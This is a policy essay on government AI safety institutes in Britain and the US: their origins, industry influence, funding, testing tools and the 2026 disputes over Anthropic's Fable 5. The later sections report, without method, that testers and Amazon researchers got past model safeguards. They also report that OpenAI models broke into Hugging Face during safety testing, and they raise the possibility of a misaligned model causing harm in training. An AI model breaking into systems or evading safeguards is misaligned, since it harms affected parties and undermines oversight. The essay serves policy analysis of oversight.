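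The White House has also overridden a developer's decision to release a model. In June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the administration issued a security directive against the model. Officials were concerned that users could get around the safeguards meant to prevent cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off all users of Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar described the directive as the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public and had to be shut off.

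A regulator that served the industry would be unlikely to do this to a company worth nearly $1 trillion. But the directive also shows that when a government has power over releases and publishes no pass mark, the public can't tell what standard it is applying. AISI had been able to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, so a rule against models with breakable safeguards would have shut down the whole industry. If officials had a narrower rule that applied to Fable 5 but not to its competitors, they had not made it public. Three months later, ABC News reports, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" without explaining how anyone would monitor it.

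Under the June order, federal agencies also decide which models are powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". American officials have therefore begun to set their own thresholds, though for deciding which models to examine rather than which are too dangerous to release.

Developers can still keep a model from the testers and write their own rules for what a bad result means. The White House can keep results from the public and can sometimes get a model withdrawn, as happened to Anthropic. A legal right of access would let testers examine a model that its developer refused to hand over, but it wouldn't help researchers, customers or small competitors if the White House then withheld the findings.

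## Whether industry led governments to choose model testing

Developers have power over access and pass marks, but this does not show that they chose model testing in the first place. Between 2021 and 2023, developers' staff helped invent the methods, and some companies asked the American government to spend more on them. There is much less evidence that developers steered the British government, which set up the first institute.

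### Four kinds of influence

The claim that industry "led" governments to testing can mean at least four things, and each would leave different traces:

- Developers lobbied for it. The evidence would be letters, submissions or minutes in which a company asks a government for testing before the government has decided.
- Developers supplied the methods. Papers and software by their staff, later used by officials, would be enough to establish this.
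- Developers endorsed testing afterwards. Press statements would show it, but a company can applaud an idea it had nothing to do with.
- Developers shaped the work through staff, seats and funding. Staff lists, membership lists and accounts can establish a connection. To show that the connection mattered, a critic would also need a decision that came out differently because of it.

Lobbying is closest to what critics mean when they say that developers chose the system. It is also the hardest to rule out, because much of it happens in private.

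### The proposal of 2021

Two years before the first safety institute, Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, urged governments to measure AI for themselves. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark was a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. They planned to spend "significant time" discussing the proposal with policymakers, so Clark was openly lobbying, in a broad sense.

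But Whittlestone and Clark were lobbying for something quite different from today's institutes. They gave priority to systems already in use. One of the tests they wanted to build on was Gender Shades, a 2018 study that found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less well for some genders and skin types than for others. Another was NIST's follow-up, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems. They wanted governments to run such tests continuously. They also suggested keeping a national record of harms from AI, tracking which economic tasks AI systems were doing, and monitoring who controlled the necessary talent, data and computing power. This last proposal is research on market structure, one of the subjects that critics say testing has displaced.

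In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark rejected privileged access to companies' internal information, except for some confidential sharing about security threats. They imagined officials studying whatever an ordinary customer could buy. A government that followed this plan would have had little use for pre-deployment testing and would have built something closer to what the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for in 2024.

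Critics can still find support in the proposal, because Whittlestone and Clark expected measurement to give governments tools with "a lighter touch than regulation", which a company might want. But they also expected it to speed up regulation, and they warned that without active government involvement, industry could capture the standards and "mark their own work". British officials repeatedly used nearly the same phrase in 2023, but it is a common British expression, so the similarity proves little.

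In their acknowledgements, Whittlestone and Clark thanked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Matt Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. In April 2023 Clifford began advising the prime minister on setting up the taskforce that later became AISI. The idea could therefore have reached the government through someone who had read it in draft. It is not known whether it did, and the taskforce began with a different purpose.

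### How the method narrowed

The institutes adopted a method much closer to the one in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023). The paper proposed testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them for harm. Its nine examples of dangerous capabilities include carrying out cyber-attacks, acquiring weapons, persuading people and spreading copies of itself. AISI's opening agenda covered many of the same topics.

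Thirteen of the 21 authors worked for developers: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Clark, at Anthropic. The other eight, from universities and non-profits, included Whittlestone, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. Supplying methods is therefore the best-documented way that industry influenced governments.

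Shevlane and colleagues excluded "structural risks", which depend especially on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, from their scope because they thought model evaluation "sheds less light" on them. They also warned that people might trust evaluations too much and that nobody can fully anticipate a model's behaviour before deployment. Several of the critics' objections were therefore already in the paper. A government that used its tests could still easily adopt its scope too, because the tests were ready to use and nothing comparable existed for, say, the effects of market concentration.

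The paper asked more of governments than they adopted. Shevlane and colleagues told policymakers to mandate external audits of highly capable models and to write evaluations into the rules on deployment. Britain and America took up the testing but left it voluntary. The paper also told developers to "educate policymakers" and take part in setting standards, which sounds like an invitation to lobby. But if this was an industry plan, governments left out the requirements that would have bound the industry.

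In the US, companies also lobbied for public spending on AI evaluation before the government announced its institute. In April 2023 Anthropic publicly urged Congress to give NIST more money for measuring AI systems, and OpenAI made a similar request in a submission to the government that year.

Developers asked for more than testing, however. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the US should create an agency to license the most capable models, with safety tests and independent audits. He may have expected Congress to ignore the suggestion, or may have thought that licensing would hold back smaller rivals, but the request still went well beyond voluntary testing. The AI Now Institute's account of audits also cites the business lobby's older support for voluntary frameworks, but that support is evidence that the lobby prefers voluntary rules in general,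 not model evaluation in particular.

### The British taskforce changes its purpose

The American and Japanese institutes were set up after Britain began preparing for the Bletchley summit, so the British decision matters most. Britain made it in stages, and the first stage had little to do with testing.

On 24 April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, described a "government-industry taskforce" modelled on the one that bought Covid vaccines. It would give Britain its own capability in large AI models, spread their use through the economy and spend money on infrastructure and public services. The first pilots in public services were due within six months. The announcement mentions developing safe and reliable models with the industry, but not testing other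 companies' models.

By September the taskforce's purpose had changed, and it was recruiting researchers to assess the risks of the most advanced models. The renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called technical evaluations "critical" and said that a neutral third party had to develop them, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". If developers had planned from the start for the taskforce to test models, the April announcement would probably have mentioned it, since industry had a larger formal role in the April plan than in the later one.

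Shevlane and colleagues published their paper between the two announcements. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June. He described the change to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had asked for a research team that could help the government work out suitable "guardrails", and Hogarth called the core objective "state capacity". He said companies were making an "earnest attempt" to assess their own models, but he did not think the government could keep relying on them.

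Hogarth also told the peers that the taskforce had begun with national security because people "inside the frontier community" had started to point to cyber and biological risks. Hogarth wanted to deal with those first and build capacity in other areas in parallel. This is probably the most useful statement for the critics in the British evidence, because it means the government took its early priorities partly from people who were building the technology or working close to those who were. But the "frontier community" also includes academics and non-profit researchers, and Hogarth did not say that any company had asked for evaluations.

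Officials had heard proposals centred on deployment when they gave priority to security. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the same hearing that he had chaired a group that fed ideas to the taskforce on the department's behalf. He said the ideas involved working closely with teams that were putting AI to use, for example in call centres that deal with the public, and that none concerned defence.

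Stability AI, a London company that releases open models, took a different position at the hearing. Ben Brooks, its head of public policy, welcomed the taskforce but objected to concentrating on models from "two, three or maybe four companies" around San Francisco. He asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy and expected regulators to set minimum standards of reliability for products such as financial chatbots. Stability AI would have gained from more competition, as the largest developers might gain from less. But its evidence makes it hard to attribute a single position to industry, because here a developer was asking the government to work on market structure and deployment, subjects that critics say developers preferred to avoid.

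### The reasons ministers gave

Sunak (2023) announced the AI Safety Institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit. He argued that it was needed because only developers were testing the safety of AI, competition gave them an incentive to hurry, and only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", as a matter of principle and because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand.

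Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied the same day, in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), that the last argument ignored years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. His objection is a good reason not to delay all regulation, but a weaker reason not to test new models, whose abilities had repeatedly surprised even their developers.

The CBI (2023), Britain's main employers' group, welcomed the government's promise not to rush into new laws, but asked it to balance its work on "frontier" challenges with immediate support for governance and adoption. This endorsement came from employers in general, after the government had chosen its approach, and they welcomed the lack of new laws more than the testing.

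Sunak's own explanation carries limited weight, since a politician who had given in to lobbyists would be unlikely to admit it. Still, he was open about the developers' part in the decision. In his speech, he cited their warnings about extreme risks as a reason for leaders to act, and said that "many of those working on this" agreed that companies should not assess themselves. He also boasted that all the leading AI companies had chosen Britain for their European headquarters. A prime minister who wants to keep them there has a reason to avoid policies that would drive them away, even if no company makes a threat.

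### The pledges to the White House and at Bletchley

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and Stability AI joined them in September. One commitment was to test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts. The White House said it had secured the commitments, which suggests that the government pressed for them, but a government would also say that about terms the companies had offered.

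Araujo and colleagues report a worry that oversight may suffer if it rests on voluntary commitments that "originated from the private sector". This wording describes the commitments as the companies' own idea, but Araujo and colleagues do not trace who drafted them. In October 2023 President Biden went further than the companies had by ordering developers of the most advanced models to share their safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

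By early September, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised Britain's taskforce "deep model access". A larger group reached an agreement on testing at Bletchley on 2 November. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI, and eleven governments, counting the European Union as one. The chair's summary from the UK Government calls the agreement "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release.

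The UK government presented this as a loss of control for companies, saying that responsibility for deciding whether advanced AI was safe would no longer sit "solely with the companies". According to The Independent, Sunak conceded that binding requirements would probably be needed, but wanted to act quickly without laws for the time being. The companies therefore agreed to more scrutiny than they had faced before, but less than they might have faced later. Their signatures are good evidence that they found the arrangement acceptable, but not that they proposed it, particularly as several then took months to give AISI access.

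### Former employees and consortium seats

Four of the 21 people who wrote the extreme-risks paper soon had roles in the British effort. Bengio and Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board. Divya Siddarth came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Jade Leung, whom the paper lists under OpenAI, joined in October 2023 and was chief technology officer by the following May. The first research team also included people who had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft.

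These moves made it easier for the paper's methods to reach the government. However, Leung arrived after the September turn to evaluations, so the appointment could have influenced how AISI tested models but not the decision to test them. According to the paper, only Leung of the four came from a developer, although Christiano had earlier run a team at OpenAI.

Developers did not have seats on the first advisory board either. Three of its seven initial members were national security officials, including the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a fourth was a family doctor. Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth replied that more appointments would follow. Leaving out critics of industry is a fault, but it is not the same as giving industry seats. The presence of security officials explains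 the early emphasis on cyber-attacks and biological weapons at least as well as industry influence does.

Hogarth's own position was more awkward because he had invested in some AI companies. He told the peers that a senior civil servant had gone through every investment with him and that he was selling those that conflicted with his role as chair. The committee's chair suggested that the department publish the details. Selling shares removes a financial interest, but a person's friends and assumptions can still influence their decisions.

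Heidy Khlaaf's career is a reason not to read too much into these ties to developers. Khlaaf led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, while at OpenAI, and in 2023 led the security firm Trail of Bits' work with the taskforce on cyber risks. Khlaaf is now at the AI Now Institute and has become one of the sharpest critics of how AI companies define safety. In 2023 few people had tested advanced models outside the companies that made them, so a government that refused to hire anyone who had worked for a developer would have turned away some of the people best able to criticise those companies.

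In America, companies got a formal role. In February 2024 the Commerce Department announced a consortium to support the US institute, with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, as well as universities, non-profits and companies that use AI. The consortium was to help with guidelines for red teaming and capability evaluations, among other subjects, which gave developers a say in how the tests would work. But the government had announced the institute three months earlier, and membership alone doesn't prove that developers influenced the institute's later work. To prove that, a critic would have to find a guideline that changed because a developer objected to it.

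### The non-profits that wanted testing

Organisations other than developers also had an interest in evaluation. Of the six outside partners that the taskforce named in September 2023, only Trail of Bits was a commercial firm. The others were ARC Evals, Redwood Research, RAND, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for AI Safety. By the end of October, the taskforce had 11 partners, in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models (Hogarth, 2023, *Second progress report*).

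Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* describes a conflict of interest in AI evaluation. Many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with supposedly independent policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, so the policy groups are in effect campaigning for work for their "sister organisations". As an example of a related problem, Leicht cites Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety and was involved both in drafting a Californian AI safety bill and in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht says that this was eventually remedied, but that it probably reduced political support for the cause.

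Leicht names no funders. The best known is Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which had made grants to RAND, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. It had reason to want more testing because it thought advanced AI could be catastrophic. This supports the defenders' reply that industry did not persuade governments to choose testing, since people who feared the technology were also using their own money to push for it. But the two groups overlapped, as Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and ARC Evals needed developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

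Leicht proposes resolving the conflict by separating the people who carry out evaluations from those who argue for them. Evaluators would become ordinary contractors, hired by bodies with no stake in the evaluation business, such as government safety institutes.

### Nine papers out of 80

If developers had wanted evaluation to become the main approach to AI safety, one might expect them to have done a lot of it themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorts each into one category.

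| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Understanding the inner workings of models | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| All other subjects | 11 | 14% |

Only 9 of the 80 papers were mainly about safety evaluations. Developers published more than three times as many on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. Governments therefore probably did not simply copy developers' research priorities.

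The count is weaker evidence about lobbying. Delaney and colleagues left out unpublished work and anything companies released in a form other than a paper, which may exclude many of the tests companies run on their own models. A single paper can also have more influence than thirty others. Delaney and colleagues take their definition of safety evaluations from a paper by Shevlane and colleagues, which would add only one to the total.

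Delaney and colleagues' discussion of incentives is more helpful to the critics. They write that developers might prefer to design evaluations themselves so that they can shape them to their own benefit, for example by making tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. But they treat this conflict of interest, which makes critics suspicious of testing, as a reason for governments and philanthropists to support evaluation work too, as a check on the companies.

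### Why testing could suit developers anyway

The evidence for the four kinds of influence is uneven. Developers' staff supplied much of the testing method, and companies endorsed government testing by signing up to it. Former employees brought expertise to the British institute, and companies sat on the American consortium, but neither is known to have changed a decision. Lobbying for public funding of evaluation is documented in the United States. In Britain, no published document shows a developer persuading ministers to choose testing over liability rules, competition policy or studies of AI in use. The claim that developers chose the system is therefore unproven for Britain, where it matters most.

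Developers could have benefited from model testing even if they did not lead governments to choose it. Leicht calls evaluations a "relatively inoffensive policy platform". They seem scientifically neutral, every political camp can accept them, and they put little burden on companies as long as the requirements stay light. A minister who wants to act quickly, avoid a fight in parliament and keep AI companies in the country can choose such a policy without being lobbied.

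Leicht also describes a benefit to developers that builds up over time. Evaluators report an alarming ability, the developer releases the model anyway, and no disaster follows. When a later test finds something worse, opponents of regulation can point to the earlier warnings and ask why anyone should listen this time. Developers don't have to plan this, because it happens whenever governments pay for tests but attach no consequences to the results.

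People with quite different aims want the same information. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for governments to track dangerous capabilities so that they know when to stop development. Its proposals include mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Few developers would choose this set of measures, though most have accepted voluntary tests.

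Better evidence on who chose testing probably exists. The British government changed the taskforce's purpose between late April and early September 2023. Minutes and correspondence from those months would show whether developers asked for the change or officials had already decided on it when they asked developers for access.

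## Whether testing was the fastest way to build state capacity

Whoever first suggested testing to ministers, officials have defended it mainly on practical grounds. They say it gave governments state capacity, the ability to understand a field and act in it with their own staff, tools and information. Their argument has four steps:

1. In 2023 governments did not understand advanced AI well enough to make good policy on it.
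2. Testing models gives them knowledge, staff and tools without waiting for a law.
3. The knowledge is useful for whatever policy they choose later, including strict regulation.
4. Governments were therefore right to start with testing.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that governments can develop effective rules only "if they understand the technology better than they do today". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in UK AISI's May 2024 progress report that premature or overly broad regulation can damage innovation. In oral evidence to the UK Parliament, a government witness said the plan was to build public sector capability first, notably through AISI, and then act quickly.

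In the podcast *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the American institute, argued that governments should do this work themselves. She said that many independent researchers cannot afford enough computing power for thorough tests, and that private companies now do much of the inventing that governments once did.

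Even if all of this is true, another approach might have taught governments more in the same time, which would make testing the wrong place to start.

### Money, staff and first tests

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department responsible for AI employed one AI researcher, who advised the minister. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. It now has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

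The American institute has had far less money. *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports funding of up to $10 million in 2024 and up to $10 million more in January 2026. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still considers it underfunded. Knight recalls that the government institute was "slow to come on" after its formal start in February 2024. It made its first agreements with developers that August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

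| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Initial money | £100 million (April 2023) | Up to $10 million (2024) |
| Institute announced | October 2023 | November 2023 |
| Developers agree to testing | November 2023 | August 2024 |
| First test before a model's release | By March 2024 | By October 2024, jointly with Britain |
| Latest funding | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Up to $10 million (January 2026) |

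Britain took about 11 months to get from its first funding to its first pre-deployment test. America took less than 12 months from announcing its institute to do the same, with less than a tenth of Britain's initial budget. This is good evidence for the defenders, because it suggests that a government can start testing quickly even without much money. But the Americans had help with their first test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they ran jointly with a British team that had already been testing models for most of a year.

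The British figures also make the institute look a little better than they should. The £100 million was originally meant for building and adopting AI, so ministers did not set it all aside for testing. The department also had expertise beyond its single researcher of June 2023. It housed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, founded by the government in 2018, which had published a long review of bias in automated decisions. The centre's staff knew a good deal about algorithms in recruitment and policing, but they did not test unreleased language models.

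### Inspect

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free for anyone to use. An evaluator gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to a model and a rule for scoring the answers. The software runs the test and records what happened, and the evaluator can repeat it on a different model. A university or a foreign government can therefore start from working software instead of writing its own.

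Hogarth also reported that month that AISI's staff had built AI agents that ranked among the top three entries on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. Within a year, the institute could evidently do its own technical work without having to rely on contractors.

Inspect also shows that this capacity is concentrated in testing models rather than in studying how people use them. A health regulator could use Inspect to test a medical chatbot on 1,000 invented patients and count the wrong answers. It would need people who know how to study a hospital ward to learn whether tired nurses notice those errors.

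### Compared with legislation and with existing regulators

Testing looks very fast compared with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine those developers began a year later.

Counting from the 2021 proposal overstates the gap, because the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models and legislators added them later. The EU brought these duties into effect less than three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and could impose fines less than four years after it. That is still much slower than 11 months, but by December 2026 the EU could enforce duties on developers, while AISI still had no legal right to see a model.

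The EU also opened its AI Office in 2024, more than a year before the duties applied. Governments can develop testing and legislation at the same time. They can recruit experts while legislators debate a bill, and the prospect of a law gives them a reason to do so.

Existing regulators are harder to compare because nobody seems to have published how long they took to hire AI specialists. In Britain progress was slow. The government set aside £10 million in February 2024 to improve regulators' AI skills, and in July 2025 a minister was still describing support for regulators on "their AI capability needs" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

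But those regulators had to share a tenth of what the taskforce had received. That difference in funding would probably have put the taskforce ahead anyway, so its lead doesn't show that the regulators were slow to learn. A few regulators were also quick. Britain's competition authority, which already employed data scientists, began a review of the market for large AI models in May 2023 and published its first report that September, before the safety institute existed. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an Office of Technology in February 2023.

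### The American return to testing

The most important test of whether this capacity was useful came in spring 2026, when the American government changed its policy. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Yet within 15 months the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that future models should go through a process before release, "just like an FDA drug".

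A safety institute's test apparently did not cause this reversal. If one had, it would be the best possible case for the defenders. The alarm began when Anthropic announced Mythos, which it had decided was too dangerous to release to the public. Axios traces the policy change to that model and then to GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities. AISI's April tests gave officials independent evidence about both models, but neither Axios nor Goldman credits a government test with changing the policy.

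The episode better supports the claim that expertise is useful for later policies. When the White House changed its mind, CAISI already had agreements with two developers, nearly two years of practice and more than 40 completed evaluations. It signed agreements with three more companies within weeks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the June executive order might build on CAISI's existing evaluations and pointed to the institute's concentration of technical expertise. If the administration had closed the institute in 2025, it would have had to recruit a new team during a scare.

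Even so, the order gave the classified cyber tests to other agencies, and officials soon halted CAISI's public reports. The administration was also careless with CAISI even as it rediscovered a need for the office. In April, the administration dismissed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic employee, after days in the post, and officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment.

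The order was mild. Trump had scrapped an earlier version two weeks before, after what CIO Dive calls industry pushback. The White House stressed that companies would share models voluntarily and wrote, in a post quoted in San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". According to Axios, developers saw a need to cooperate "to avoid more draconian steps". A voluntary scheme was easy to set up because a testing office already existed, which is useful in an emergency and also convenient for the companies.

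### The block on Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. This was a far stronger step than the order, and a safety institute had little visible part in it. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. Both the US government and AISI had tested it before launch, according to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got restricted information about cyber-attacks out of the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

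Amazon's finding may have been less serious than it sounded. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. A safety institute is well placed to check this claim by running the same prompts on other models. Neither Nolan nor Anthropic mentions CAISI doing so before the block. If it did not, the government acted without using the testing capacity it already had.

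CAISI researchers afterwards tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It is plausible that the testing helped change the government's decision, but this account comes from Anthropic, which wanted the controls lifted and does not say how much the result influenced the decision.

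The same model is an awkward case for AISI. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that could yield instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this, and replied that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on the risks.

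### What British tests have changed

That advice is a fairly good example of a test affecting what a government did, because the minister linked it directly to the risks from Mythos. But she also said many basic precautions would blunt the new models' attacks. Companies should have been installing updates and checking passwords long before Mythos.

The evidence is stronger for changes to developers' safeguards. In the best example, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses AISI had found in GPT-5 before releasing the model. There is good reason to think these fixes made the public safer, although OpenAI could have declined to make them.

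AISI's influence on ministers became more visible in November 2026. AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI also warned in the letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

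Burnham praised Rishi Sunak for founding AISI and called it "a global asset" (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and he told MPs that his intervention came from conversations with companies and other leaders as well as AISI. AISI gave him technical advice from inside the government, so he did not have to take the companies' word for everything. A prime minister in early 2023 would have had much less advice of this kind.

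None of these cases produced a law, and three years after the taskforce began, the government was still gathering evidence for legislation it had not introduced. In April 2026, a member of parliament asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use and that AISI's role was to build an evidence base for decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

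### Other kinds of expertise

Critics can accept all the milestones and still argue that the government became good only at testing models. Someone who can get a model to reveal a dangerous recipe may know nothing about how a bank uses that model to refuse loans, or how a court should divide the blame for a mistaken refusal. Knight, who helped build the American institute, also said that people "need to shift away" from treating tests of a general model as a guarantee of safety in use.

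Early hires and tools may also influence later decisions. A government with 100 people who test models will be tempted to treat its next AI problem as something to test, and will tend to fund the work its staff already do. In October 2026 the Treasury offered £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs, alongside the £120 million for AISI. The comparison is rough, because the Treasury did not say how many years the larger sum covers, and AISI does more than testing. AISI's staff have also shown they can change direction, publishing more on safeguards and alignment than on evaluation in 2025.

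Dependence on developers is a more serious weakness, because state capacity is supposed to mean a government's own staff, tools and information. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to provide technical staff to work alongside the US government's evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This help is useful, but a government that relies on it can do less on its own than you would expect from its budget and staff numbers.

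### Whether testers can keep up

The advantage of an early start also wears off. The AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of trends from its tests, two years after testing began. According to the report, AI performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. At that rate, performance would increase eightfold in two years, so early results soon go out of date. The skill of testing stays useful for longer, but testers have to keep writing harder tasks.

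By July 2026 many testers were struggling to keep up. Some told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. Costs were rising too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, wanted to build a harder cyber test using unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so the full $10 million that Congress allowed in January for expanding CAISI would buy at most 200.

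Most of the testers Axios names work or have worked for private organisations, and the government institutes may have more resources. AISI has its own access to large computers, and government testers may be able to get software flaws from their countries' security agencies. But more money wouldn't solve every problem. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, attributes the short deadlines and limited access to the voluntary system, in which testers "have to stay on [the companies'] good side".

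Governments may also have built their capacity around testing models too late in development. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders should examine it before it is ready for release. An institute with experienced testers could switch to earlier testing more easily than a government starting from nothing, but only if developers gave its staff earlier access to their models.

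### Fastest at what

Testing was probably the fastest way for governments to find out what unreleased models could do. Britain had useful results within a year, and the main alternative was to rely on developers' own claims. What governments learned has since led developers to fix problems before release and improved the advice ministers receive, which are real benefits even if no law has followed.

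The evidence does not show that testing was the fastest way to build every kind of state capacity. Britain never gave its regulators comparable money to study AI in use, so nobody knows how quickly they would have learned. The competition authority's four-month review suggests at least some of them would have learned quickly. AISI can now tell the prime minister within days of testing a model that it is dangerous, but it still lacks the power to act on that finding by stopping the developer from releasing the model.

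## Whether testing crowded out liability, market structure and deployment research

Britain gave its testing taskforce £100 million and gave all its regulators together £10 million to improve their AI skills. The gap shows what ministers preferred, but it does not show that testing crowded anything out. Testing crowded out other work only if governments would have done that work without safety institutes. Critics need evidence that they would have, and the AI Now Institute's 2023 argument about audits offered little.

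### Money, staff and political attention

Testing could take public money, specialist staff or political attention from other work. Money is the easiest to trace. Before British ministers chose testing, they had promised the £100 million for building and adopting AI, including pilots in public services. The switch displaced pilots that might have taught officials something about AI in use, but the original plan contained nothing for liability law or competition policy. No published budget is known to have cut either field to pay for an institute, and a critic would need one to show that testing took their money. The American institute has received up to $10 million at a time, which is too little to matter much.

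Without the institutes, most people who test models for governments would probably have gone to developers, universities or private evaluators. Few of them are lawyers or competition economists. Some might have joined regulators as data scientists, and AISI has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which few other public bodies can match. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many of AISI's staff came from regulators or how long those regulators took to replace them.

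The claim that testing crowded out other approaches is most plausible for political attention, because ministers and legislators can deal with only a few AI proposals a year. Without the institutes, public alarm after ChatGPT might have led to binding laws, but it might equally have led only to a summit and a declaration. The best evidence of displacement would be a politician turning down a stricter measure and pointing to an institute's work instead.

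Politicians have mentioned a government safety institute's work at least twice when discussing compulsory safety measures. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. His veto message mentioned the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. In April 2026 Britain's AI minister answered a question about compulsory safety assessments partly by describing AISI's role in building evidence.

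Neither case gives the critics much support. Newsom listed the institute among several efforts. His main objection, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), was that the bill set strict standards by model size and paid too little attention to whether a system was used in a risky setting. The critics' own point about deployment context therefore did more to defeat the bill than testing did. Neither proposal would have changed victims' rights to compensation or the number of firms that control AI.

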